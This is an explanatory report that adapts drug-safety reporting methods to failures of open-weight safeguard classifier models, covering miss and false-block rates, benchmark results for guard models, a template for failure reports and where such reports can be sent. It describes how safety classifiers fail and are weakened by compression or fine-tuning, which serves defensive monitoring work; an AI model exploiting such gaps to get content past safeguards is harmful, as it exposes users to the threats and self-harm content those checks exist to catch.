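# Reporting failures of open-weight AI safeguard models after release: methods from drug safety monitoring

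## Safeguard models and drug safety monitoring: the background

A safeguard model is a classifier that labels text, images or other content as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy, which is a written set of rules or categories. Safeguard models are also called guard models or guardrail models. Companies that run chatbots, forums and games use them to screen what people write and what AI systems answer. Many are open-weight, meaning that the organisation that trained the model publishes its parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI have released open-weight safeguard models.

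Every safeguard model makes mistakes, and some appear only in use. The publisher of open weights has trouble learning of these because the model runs on other people's computers. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A drug company cannot watch every patient who takes its tablets, so regulators collect reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers, look for patterns and act on what they find. This work is called pharmacovigilance, and it involves detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, chiefly after they go on sale. Safeguard models have no established system like this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that governments should build one for AI in general, because many risks depend on context and appear only after deployment.

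### One message, from input to action

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) illustrate the task in *Llama Guard* with a short conversation. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. Llama Guard, the safeguard model that Meta released with the paper, judges the question and the reply separately. Each time, it receives one block of text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" for the question, and for the reply it outputs "unsafe" and, on a second line, O3, the code for criminal planning.

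The label doesn't block anything by itself, so the deployer (whoever runs the model in a product or service) has to write the code that acts on it. That code might withhold the reply about the tiger, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or merely log it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a later safeguard model, likewise says that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions.

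Many deployers act on a score instead of a word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first token is "unsafe". Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a rule. In the setting that Google used for its evaluation, the score is

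P(violation) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A deployer who blocks scores above 0.5 will block this message, while another who uses the same weights with a threshold of 0.8 will let it through.

Some services also run several models in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model to review the flagged content. Content that the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model, so a failure may come from how the models are combined as much as from any one model.

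### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Safeguard models differ mainly in where the policy is stored. In the older type, training builds the policy into the weights. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories (violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, criminal planning), and the researchers trained Llama Guard on three quarters of them. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, has 14 categories, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Google trained ShieldGemma on six types of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) adds levels of risk to its categories.

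Llama Guard's categories are only partly fixed. A deployer can replace the categories in its input with others, add two to four examples of each, or train the model further on new guidelines. Inan and colleagues removed categories at random during training so that the model would learn to apply only those listed in its input. However, the examples it was originally trained on follow Meta's guidelines.

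The newer type of safeguard model takes the whole policy as an input. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The deployer supplies a policy and the content to classify, and the model returns a conclusion with its written reasoning. A gaming forum could write rules on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write rules on fake reviews. Deployers can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a traditional classifier needs retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

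Smaller models of this type followed in 2026. In August, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presented a 3-billion-parameter model that answers a plain-language question about a text or image with a score. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, followed in October. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat. The same month, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced a model that answers many policy questions in a single pass.

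The division affects how reports of failures can be interpreted. Deployers of a model with fixed categories mostly share one policy, so a report from one of them is relevant to the others. When each deployer supplies its own policy, the fault may lie in the wording of that policy rather than in the model.

### Misses and false blocks

A miss, or false negative, is disallowed content that the model lets through. A false block, or false positive, is allowed content that the model flags. False blocks long predate language models. Ponak and colleagues recall that in 1996 residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter flagged four letters in the town's name.

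Whether a decision counts as a miss or a false block depends on the policy. Llama Guard's guidelines, for example, forbid any reply to a person expressing suicidal intent that does not link to health resources, even if the reply is entirely supportive. Passing such a reply is a miss under those guidelines, but flagging it would be a false block under a policy without that rule.

Two ratios summarise how often a model errs. Recall is the share of disallowed content that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is really disallowed. Suppose a deployer screens 10,000 messages, of which 200 break its policy (the numbers are invented):

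| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed | 160 | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Allowed | 240 (false blocks) | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The model flags 160 of the 200 prohibited messages, so its recall is 80%. It flags 400 messages in total, so its precision is 160/400, or 40%. It wrongly flags only 2.4% of allowed messages, but allowed messages are so numerous that they still make up most of what it flags. Raising the threshold would reduce false blocks but usually add misses.

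Precision is easier to measure than recall. A reviewer can measure precision by reading the 400 flagged messages. To measure recall, someone has to find the 40 misses among the 9,600 messages that the model passed, or about one in every 240.

Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. A model that flagged everything would have perfect recall but, in this example, a precision of 2%. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, warns that a model can get a high safety score by flagging indiscriminately. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that they differ widely in how they balance precision and recall.

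### What publishing the weights changes

Customers can use CoPE-B-S1 by sending content to Zentropi's servers through an API, or they can download the model and run it themselves. With the API, Zentropi can count requests, study errors where its terms allow, and replace a faulty version for every customer at once. When customers run the model themselves, Zentropi receives the messages and labels only if the customers choose to share them. Many deployers want this independence. Inan and colleagues published Llama Guard's weights so that people could use the model without relying on paid APIs and could adapt it to their own needs.

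After release, the maintainer, the organisation that publishes the model and can issue new versions, can see little more than a download count. OpenAI's page for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on the model-hosting site Hugging Face has shown 5,595 downloads in a month. A download may lead to an afternoon's experiment or to a service that screens millions of messages a day, and each adds one to the count. The count therefore cannot be used to measure exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

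No single page counts all the downloads. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a listing for people who run models on their own computers, separately shows about 8,200 downloads of the smaller version. Another copy, on Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page from an account named scikit-plots, had 15 downloads in a month. That page lists the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b as the copy's parent, so the listed parentage does not link the copy to OpenAI's safeguard release.

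Copies can also differ from the original. Featherless' *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advertises a hosted version taken from a third party's account, which is stored in an eight-bit format and can process at most about 32,000 tokens of text. A Featherless customer who finds a failure would also have to test the original to learn whether the fault lies in OpenAI's weights, the conversion or the host's settings. The licence permits all of this, as well as further training. Gailmard and colleagues point out that people who fine-tune a model can unintentionally introduce new risks, or weaken its safety features.

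People may also use the model for other purposes. OpenAI recommends against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but it tested the model's safety in that role because nobody can prevent that use once the weights are public (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025).

When a maintainer fixes a fault, it releases the correction as a new set of files. Old copies keep working, and the maintainer cannot force users to switch and may not know whom to tell. OpenAI invites feedback through a community of practitioners run by ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, but this also depends on users coming forward. Drug regulators have worked with voluntary reports for more than half a century.

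### How pharmacovigilance arose

In 1937, more than 100 people in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. As Gailmard and colleagues recount, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required companies to show that their drugs worked and to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any adverse drug reactions, which are harmful and unintended responses to a medicine.

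Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb malformations in thousands of babies. At the time, countries had no common system for pooling reports of suspected drug harms. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), traces the international monitoring system to this disaster. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring, through which countries began to share individual case reports.

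Better trials before marketing would not have made such reports unnecessary, because even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of those who take it, the chance that a trial with *n* patients contains no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of containing no cases. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 30,000 patients, and one case may not arouse suspicion if the illness also occurs without the drug. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the harm.

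The same arithmetic applies to the test sets of safeguard models, except that testers can search for difficult content on purpose, which no trial can do with patients. A small test set may therefore cover a rare failure well if someone has thought of it, but searching on purpose does not help with failures that nobody foresaw. The test set for ShieldGemma had 4,500 examples, of which raters marked 40 as obscenity and 70 as violence. Google trained the model on both categories but published results only for the other four, and it limited its synthetic data to English.

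### From a report to a regulator's action

In the United States, a doctor or patient who suspects that a new drug has damaged the patient's liver can voluntarily report it to the FDA through a programme called MedWatch. They can instead tell the manufacturer, which is legally required to pass reports on to the FDA. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains how the FDA sorts manufacturers' reports. A report counts as expedited if the outcome was serious and at least one of the events is missing from the product's labelling, the official document that lists known harms. All other manufacturer reports are non-expedited.

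According to CIOMS, the report then goes through collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, and is sent on to other databases. Coders translate the doctor's description into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that different words for the same reaction are grouped under one heading.

FDA staff regularly examine the accumulated reports for signals. A signal is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof. The agency publishes a list of potential signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean that it has the risk. Investigators check the signal and, where they can, test it on independent data. The FDA may then decide that no action is necessary,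 or it can require a change to the labelling, a programme to manage the risk, or more data. The drug may also be suspended or withdrawn from sale.

For the United States, most published research on these reports uses the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which opened in 2012. On March 11, 2026, FDA moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Until then, the agency had processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products. It planned for AEMS to cover all its products by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports in real time, while FAERS published them quarterly. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change the requirements for submitting reports. The WHO programme has a global database, VigiBase. The European Union has EudraVigilance,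 and Britain collects reports through its Yellow Card scheme.

These databases contain reports of suspected drug reactions. FDA warns that AEMS includes duplicate and incomplete reports, that the information in them is unverified, and that they cannot show how often a reaction occurs. Calculating that rate requires a full count of cases and the number of people who took the drug, and voluntary reports provide neither.

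### Counterparts

The table pairs analogous parts of the two systems. The last column gives a first judgement of how well each analogy holds.

| Drug safety monitoring | Safeguard models | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Product: a medicine in a stated form and dose | An identified version of the model, with the deployer's policy and threshold | Partial |
| Manufacturer | Maintainer | Partial |
| Prescriber, who chooses the drug for a patient | Deployer, who chooses the model for a service | Partial |
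| Patient | The person whose message the model blocks, or whom a miss exposes to harm | No good counterpart |
| Adverse drug reaction | Miss or false block | Partial |
| Label listing known harms | Model card or technical report | Partial |
| Sales and prescription records | Download counts | No good counterpart |
| Regulator that receives reports and can order action | None established | No good counterpart |
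| Withdrawal from the market | Removal of the weights from the maintainer's page | No good counterpart |

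## Deciding what to report and what a report must contain

Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect on March 18, 2026, each drug safety report describes an event in one patient at a specific time. The reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused the event. If a doctor tells a company that a patient fainted after taking its tablets, the fainting counts as a suspected reaction even if the doctor gives no opinion on the cause.

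A similarly low threshold would suit safeguard models. A reportable failure can be defined as an output from an identified version of a safeguard model that someone suspects is wrong under the policy the model was applying. The output may be a wrong label or text that contains no usable label. The input may be a real message or a test. The failure does not have to have harmed anyone, and the reporter does not have to know why it happened.

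Several related terms differ from this one. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting problems with AI systems and built a new one. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. The table applies their terms, and the drug regulators' idea of a near miss, to a school forum whose safeguard model lets through a message threatening a student.

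| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | One suspected wrong output | The model labels the threat as allowed |
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour that makes wrong outputs possible | The model often passes threats phrased as jokes |
| Vulnerability | Security specialists' term for a condition that may lead to an incident | Someone could use the weakness on purpose to post threats |
| Incident | An event that has caused harm | The student reads the threat and stays away from school |
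| Near miss | An error that something else stopped before it reached anyone | A moderator deletes the threat before it appears |

Longpre and colleagues also count policy violations as incidents. For a safeguard model, that would make almost every miss in a live service an incident. Their own form has reporters say whether harm has already occurred, and that narrower test is more useful here. Another reason to treat vulnerabilities separately is that a public account of how to exploit one could help attackers before the maintainer has a fix, so it should go through a confidential channel.

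The analogy with drug reactions is weakest for misses. A false block resembles a side effect, but a miss is more like a drug that does not work. The European Medicines Agency files lack of efficacy under "other observations", alongside overdose and medication errors. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) found that regulators disagree about how to handle it. Canada requires companies to report an unusual failure of a new drug within 15 days, while the United States and the European Union require a report only if the consequences were serious. The American and European condition would be a poor rule to copy, because the purpose of a safeguard model is to catch disallowed content, and maintainers would lose most of the useful evidence if they waited for someone to get hurt.

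### Kinds of failure

Misread policies, malformed outputs, gaps in a language or topic, and failures caused by compression or fine-tuning should each have their own code, separate from misses and false blocks, because they need different fixes. One report may need two codes.

Any model that takes its policy as an input may misread that policy. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by supplying several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if the labels were right under every policy. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%. This scoring is strict, since a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, a deployer who supplies several policies should include all of them in a report, because the model might apply the same policy correctly when it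 is supplied alone.

OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model received. A report should include the reasoning, but only as a clue to what went wrong.

This warning and OpenAI's remark that dedicated classifiers can be more accurate both affect whether a failure counts as already known. Drug companies must treat a reaction as unexpected if the product's labelling omits it or describes something different in nature, severity or specificity, or if they are in doubt. By that standard, OpenAI's general remark would not make a particular weakness, such as failing to flag threats in one language, an expected failure.

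Malformed outputs are easy to recognise. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, printed several from the models they tested:

- Llama Guard 2 flagged a conversation about hiding evidence of a crime, gave a category code, and then repeated the fragment "safe://" over and over.
- The original Llama Guard labelled a harmless question about dictionaries as safe and continued with text from an Indian political news page.
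- Llama Guard 3, with a few worked examples in its prompt, answered "unsafe" twice and named no category.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Wen and colleagues say that the Llama Guard models "occasionally" failed to give a definite classification, but they publish no rates, so the examples do not show how common the problem was or whether newer models share it. The effect on users depends on the deployer's code. A malformed output becomes a miss if the code lets a message through whenever it cannot read the model's answer, and may become a false block if the code blocks the message instead.

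A safeguard model's recall can differ greatly between topics, and these gaps can change between versions, so a report that named only "Llama Guard" would be close to useless. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents and used them to test 19 safeguard models and services. On rules from the European Union's data protection law, recall fell from 60.2% for Llama Guard 2 to 24.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and to 3.4% for Llama Guard 4. On the rules of messaging platforms, recall rose across the same three models, from 36.3% to 49.4% and then 54.8%.

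Evidence on languages is thinner. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with exam-style questions in a chat setting. At its highest reasoning level, the smaller version answered 81.0% correctly in Portuguese and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these results do not directly assess how well the model classifies content, so a deployer in Brazil cannot use the 81% to estimate how many Portuguese messages the model will misjudge. Establishing a language gap requires a set of comparable messages in two or more languages, not a single miss.

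Compression stores each parameter with fewer bits, and the rounding can shift a model's scores slightly. A message that scores 0.51 in the original might score 0.49 in a compressed copy, which would let it through if the threshold were 0.5. Fine-tuning can also improve a model on one test while making it worse on another. Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on the labels in BeaverTails, a collection of conversations that people had labelled for harm. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 64.5% to 83.7% on that collection but fell from 77.2% to 75.6% on OpenAI's moderation test. A deployer who checked only BeaverTails would have missed this small drop.

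### When a benchmark and a policy disagree

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) shows how much the number of failures depends on the policy. The researchers tested 14 open models on 79,331 English samples, of which they labelled 43,393 unsafe. The samples cover eight categories: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation.

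| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 66.6% | 77.2% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 76.1% |
| EthicalEye | 270 million | 60.3% | 67.0% |
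| PoliteGuard | 110 million | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 51.1% | 74.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 65.4% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall, arguing that a miss is more dangerous than a false block, and they call the models with low recall dangerously conservative. Average recall ranged from 43% for threats to 78% for self-harm, which had only 173 samples. Qwen Guard ranked first, but it also flagged about 46% of the samples labelled safe.

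On these figures, gpt-oss-safeguard missed three quarters of the unsafe content, or roughly 32,600 samples. The origin of the labels suggests that nobody should send OpenAI a failure report for each one. About 73% of the unsafe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and no human judged them against a policy. Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample unsafe if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated it above 0.5 on any of seven measures. They also tried other cut-offs. At 0.7, the model's recall rises to 33.4% and its misses drop by almost 20,000, to about 12,900, although its answers are the same.

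Some labels may also reflect text that the models never received, because each toxicity score averages a prompt and its continuation, but the researchers evaluated prompts only. The same may be true of BeaverTails, which supplied most of the remaining unsafe samples, because its human labels apply to a question and answer together. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 36.3% of the BeaverTails samples, compared with 80.6% and 83.1% on two smaller sets of requests written to be harmful. Its overall score probably reflects both real misses and disagreements about labels, and the published results don't provide a way to separate the two.

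The policy is also uncertain, because Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard category-specific prompts but did not print them. Without the wording, readers cannot check whether a mild insult or a swear word broke the rules the model was applying. The researchers also counted Qwen Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 46.75%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first.

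The recall figures also exclude malformed outputs, which the researchers could not score. GuardReasoner's recall of 51.1% implies that it missed 48.9% of the scored unsafe samples, but a separate error analysis reports that it missed 39.0% of all unsafe samples. These figures can both be correct if about a fifth of the unsafe samples produced no usable label. The test may be partly responsible, because Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that required a one-word answer from a model trained to reason first.

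If a safeguard model doesn't flag content that someone else labeled a violation, that is only a disagreement unless the content breaks the policy the model was applying. To report it as a failure, the reporter should be able to cite the clause it breaks. If no clause covers the content, the policy has a gap. A deployer who wrote the policy can close the gap without the maintainer's help. If the model uses fixed categories, the maintainer chose what they cover, so reporters should tell the maintainer about the gap, but under a separate code from model failures. If competent readers disagree about what a clause means, the report should record both readings and leave the label undecided.

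On its own, this rule would reward narrow policies, because a model whose categories leave out threats can never fail on threats. PoliteGuard, for example, classifies text by politeness, so passing a courteous death threat would not count as a failure, though no forum should rely on it to catch one. A reporting system should therefore collect and publish policy gaps as well, without adding them to the count of model failures. Drug regulators do something similar with off-label use, the use of a medicine for a purpose that its approval does not cover. The European Medicines Agency also includes it among its "other observations", so companies can record it even when no reaction followed.

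### The four elements of a valid report

A drug report needs four items before a company can submit it to a regulator: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and a suspected reaction or other observation. Bernaus and Bournissen use the same four as the first check in a procedure meant to satisfy regulators in Canada, the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. If one is missing, the company must try to obtain it. Each of the four items has a counterpart for safeguard models.

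| Drug report | Failure report |
|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | An identifiable case: one particular input, with a case number and date |
| Identifiable reporter | Someone the maintainer can contact, under a pseudonym if necessary |
| Suspect product | The exact model file, and any other model that handled the input |
| Suspected reaction | The output that the reporter believes is wrong |

The patient is the hardest element to translate. A patient can be "identifiable" without the regulator learning their name. *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners*, a French study, lists initials, an identification number, a date of birth, age and sex as the details that count. These details indicate that the report concerns a real person and help staff recognise a second report of the same case. For a safeguard model, the input can serve both purposes, and the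 maintainer does not need to know who wrote it.

Identifying the reporter lets the maintainer ask them questions, but it may discourage people who fear a lawsuit or trouble with an employer. Only three of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues examined accept anonymous reports. Their own form makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

Drug companies must also report a medicine as suspect if the reporter believes it interacted with the suspect product. Reports on safeguard models need the same rule when a service runs several models in sequence, because otherwise they may attribute the failure to the wrong model.

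A report can meet the minimum and still be uninformative. *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa* found that 65 of 78 reports contained all four elements, but judged this insufficient for working out whether a drug had caused the reaction. More than half of the forms omitted the patient's HIV status, and about 90% omitted other illnesses.

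Mexico's official standard grades reports by how much information they contain, as *Descriptive study of adverse drug reactions in a tertiary care pediatric hospital* explains. Grade 0 covers little more than the patient, the reaction and the reporter. Grade 1 adds the dates on which the reaction began and the patient started and stopped the drug. Grade 2 adds the dose, the reason for the prescription, the consequences and the medical history, and Grade 3 adds whether the reaction reappeared. A maintainer could grade failure reports the same way, starting with the four elements and adding dates, then the full configuration, then the result of a repeat test. It could accept a Grade 0 report from a volunteer moderator but expect Grade 2 from a large company.

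### The full list of fields

A complete failure report would contain the following.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | Model name, release, download source and the hash of each weights file |
| Compression and changes | Number format, who made the conversion, and any fine-tuning |
| Policy | Full text of every policy supplied, or the fixed categories in use |
| Prompt and settings | The text around the policy, the reasoning level and any length limit |
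| Threshold | The score at which the service acts, and the score the model gave |
| Other models | Any filter that handled the input before or afterwards |
| Input | Exact or redacted text, its language, and whether it was real or a test |
| Output | Everything the model returned, including reasoning and error messages |
| Expected label | The label the reporter expected, and the clause that supports it |
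| Consequence | What the service did, and what happened to people as a result |
| Frequency | How many similar inputs the reporter tried, and how many failed |
| Dates | When the failure happened, and when the deployer installed this version |
| Contact | A name or pseudonym and a way to reply |

The hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Identical files give the same hash, and in practice any alteration gives a different one, so it identifies a copy even after someone has renamed it. Names are less reliable. Harsh and colleagues list DynaGuard with 8 billion parameters in their table of models but call the tested model DynaGuard-4B in their appendix, so a maintainer who wanted to investigate its misses would not know which model to run.

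The consequence field should record only what happened. Drug regulators call a reaction life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death when it occurred, not if a more severe reaction might have caused death. A reporter who thinks a failure could have had much worse consequences can say so in a separate comment.

Much of this list overlaps with an existing form for AI systems in general. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the form they and 32 co-authors proposed in 2025. Reporters identify the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and add tags that help set priorities. For flawed outputs, Longpre and Appel also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The frequency field above follows that advice.

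In a general flaw report, the policy is a standard for judging the system's behaviour. In a safeguard report, the policy may also be part of the model's input, so the reporter must supply its exact words, not just a title or link. The FLARE-AI form, which builds on the 2025 proposal, lets reporters give a session identifier so that the developer can look up the session in its own logs. A maintainer of open weights has no such logs, so the reporter must provide the information they would have contained, including the threshold, the file format and the raw output.

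Thirteen fields may discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues compared forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Security researchers told them that complicated forms would reduce the number of reports, while developers wanted more detail. Their compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with questions that appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. Because a safeguard model runs on the deployer's own computers, a small program could fill in the hash, format, settings, threshold, score and output automatically. The reporter would then mainly have to supply the expected label, the reason for it and the consequence.

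### Personal data and illegal content

The input is the most useful field in a report and also the most sensitive. A message about self-harm may reveal someone's name, school and state of health. Drug regulators face the same problem, and the European Medicines Agency's *Archive of development of good pharmacovigilance practices* lists guidance on masking personal data in case reports.

With a safeguard model, the deployer can check whether a failure still occurs after masking. The deployer replaces names, places and other identifying details, then runs the altered message through the same model. If the failure persists, the altered message can go into the report. If the model now gives the right label, the deployer can try a different rewording, or keep the original and state in the report that the failure disappears after redaction, since the model may have been reacting to a name. Software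 can scan for personal details, as FLARE-AI does in its free-text fields, but a person should still read the text before sending it, because rare circumstances can identify a writer even without a name.

A report must never contain sexual images of children, because in many places it is a crime to possess or send them, whatever the purpose, and the offence can extend to synthetic images. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 forms gave reporters any guidance on this. On their own form, a reporter who says that a case involves such material cannot continue and is directed to the proper authorities. Child safety organisations advised the researchers to separate the evidence from the technical report. The evidence goes to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and the technical report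 records only that the risk arose and which model was involved. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the technical report, because even a detailed description might be unlawful.

A maintainer of safeguard models could adopt this two-part procedure. The technical report would contain the file hash, the settings, the category and the wrong label, but not the input, any description of it or any hint of where to find it. Nobody should recreate the content to test the model. Other material, such as terrorist propaganda, is illegal to share in some countries and legal in others, so a deployer needs local legal advice before sending it abroad. Lawful but dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, needs restricted access. FLARE-AI is designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public part.

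### A completed report

Suppose a student forum in Brazil uses an open-weight safeguard model to find messages from people who may harm themselves, so that a moderator can contact them quickly. The model, the forum and the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | ExampleGuard-4B, release 1.2, from a third party's page; file hash 9f3c…a71e |
| Compression and changes | Four-bit conversion by the third party; no fine-tuning by the forum |
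| Policy | "Flag any message in which the writer expresses a wish to die or to hurt themselves, directly or indirectly." (complete text, in English) |
| Prompt and settings | Maintainer's standard template; no length limit reached |
| Threshold | Forum acts at 0.50; the model's score was 0.21 |
| Other models | None |
| Input | "Não aguento mais. Queria dormir e não acordar." (I can't take any more. I wish I could sleep and not wake up.) Brazilian Portuguese; real message, reworded, with the name of a school removed. The original scored 0.18 |
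| Output | "Allowed", with no reasoning |
| Expected label | Flag: the writer indirectly expresses a wish to die |
| Consequence | No alert to moderators. Another student raised the alarm six hours later, and a moderator reached the writer, who was physically unharmed |
| Frequency | Staff wrote 20 similar messages. The model missed 14 in Portuguese and 3 in English translation |
| Dates | Failure on October 6, 2026; version installed on September 14, 2026 |
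| Contact | Forum safety team, by a shared email address |

The report contains all four elements, and the policy determines the expected label. A maintainer would code the failure as a miss with a suspected language gap. The failure affected the writer, who waited six hours for help, so it is not a near miss. It counts as an incident only if the delay itself caused harm, which the forum does not know. If ExampleGuard's documentation lists Portuguese as supported and mentions no weakness in it, the failure is also unexpected.

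The cause is still unknown. The English translations make a language gap plausible, but the third party's compression could have damaged the model's Portuguese more than its English, and the forum has not run the original weights. Applying an English policy to Portuguese text could also be the cause. Whoever checks the report can test each explanation, because the report names the file and quotes the policy word for word. The 70% miss rate in the test (14 of 20) cannot be used to estimate how often the model misses such messages on the forum, because staff wrote the test messages to resemble one the model had already missed, and real students express distress in many other ways.

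## Where reports go now: issue trackers, model communities and incident databases

The Brazilian forum in the invented example now has a completed report and must decide where to send it. ExampleGuard's maintainer is the obvious recipient, but the forum runs a third party's compressed copy, so the fault may not be the maintainer's. Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The people responsible for each stage may have their own public page for complaints.

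OpenAI sorts problems with its open-weight models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, largely by cause:

| Problem | Where OpenAI sends the reporter |
|---|---|
| Questions, discussion and tips | The model's page on Hugging Face |
| A reproducible bug in OpenAI's own example code for running the models | The gpt-oss project on GitHub |
| A fault in someone else's software for running the models | That software's issue tracker or forum |
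| Generated content that violates OpenAI's policies | A form called Report Content |
| Feedback from people who use the model in safety work | The ROOST Model Community |

None of these channels is designed specifically for reporting wrong labels. A deployer whose copy of gpt-oss-safeguard missed a threat would probably choose Hugging Face or ROOST. Reporters are also expected to know roughly what caused a problem before they report it, which drug regulators do not require. OpenAI does not help people debug models they host themselves. That is understandable for a free product that people can run in many different configurations, but the operators of a small forum then have to rule out faults in their own setup without OpenAI's help.

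### GitHub issues

GitHub hosts software projects, and many maintainers keep the code for running their models there. Anyone with a free account can open an issue, a public thread about a fault or a request, in any public project that accepts them. GitHub requires only a title, but maintainers can set up a form with required fields, such as the software version. Maintainers read the issue and can ask questions, mark it as a duplicate or close it, but they do not have to respond. They can also turn on a private channel, which GitHub intends for security vulnerabilities.

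Programmers use issue trackers to report wrong outputs. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language* (Pan, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who adapted a model to translate Spanish into English and found that it answered short sentences in Arabic. The researchers searched 9,214 issues about 11 language models for words such as "bug" and "incorrect", read the matches and identified 984 bugs.

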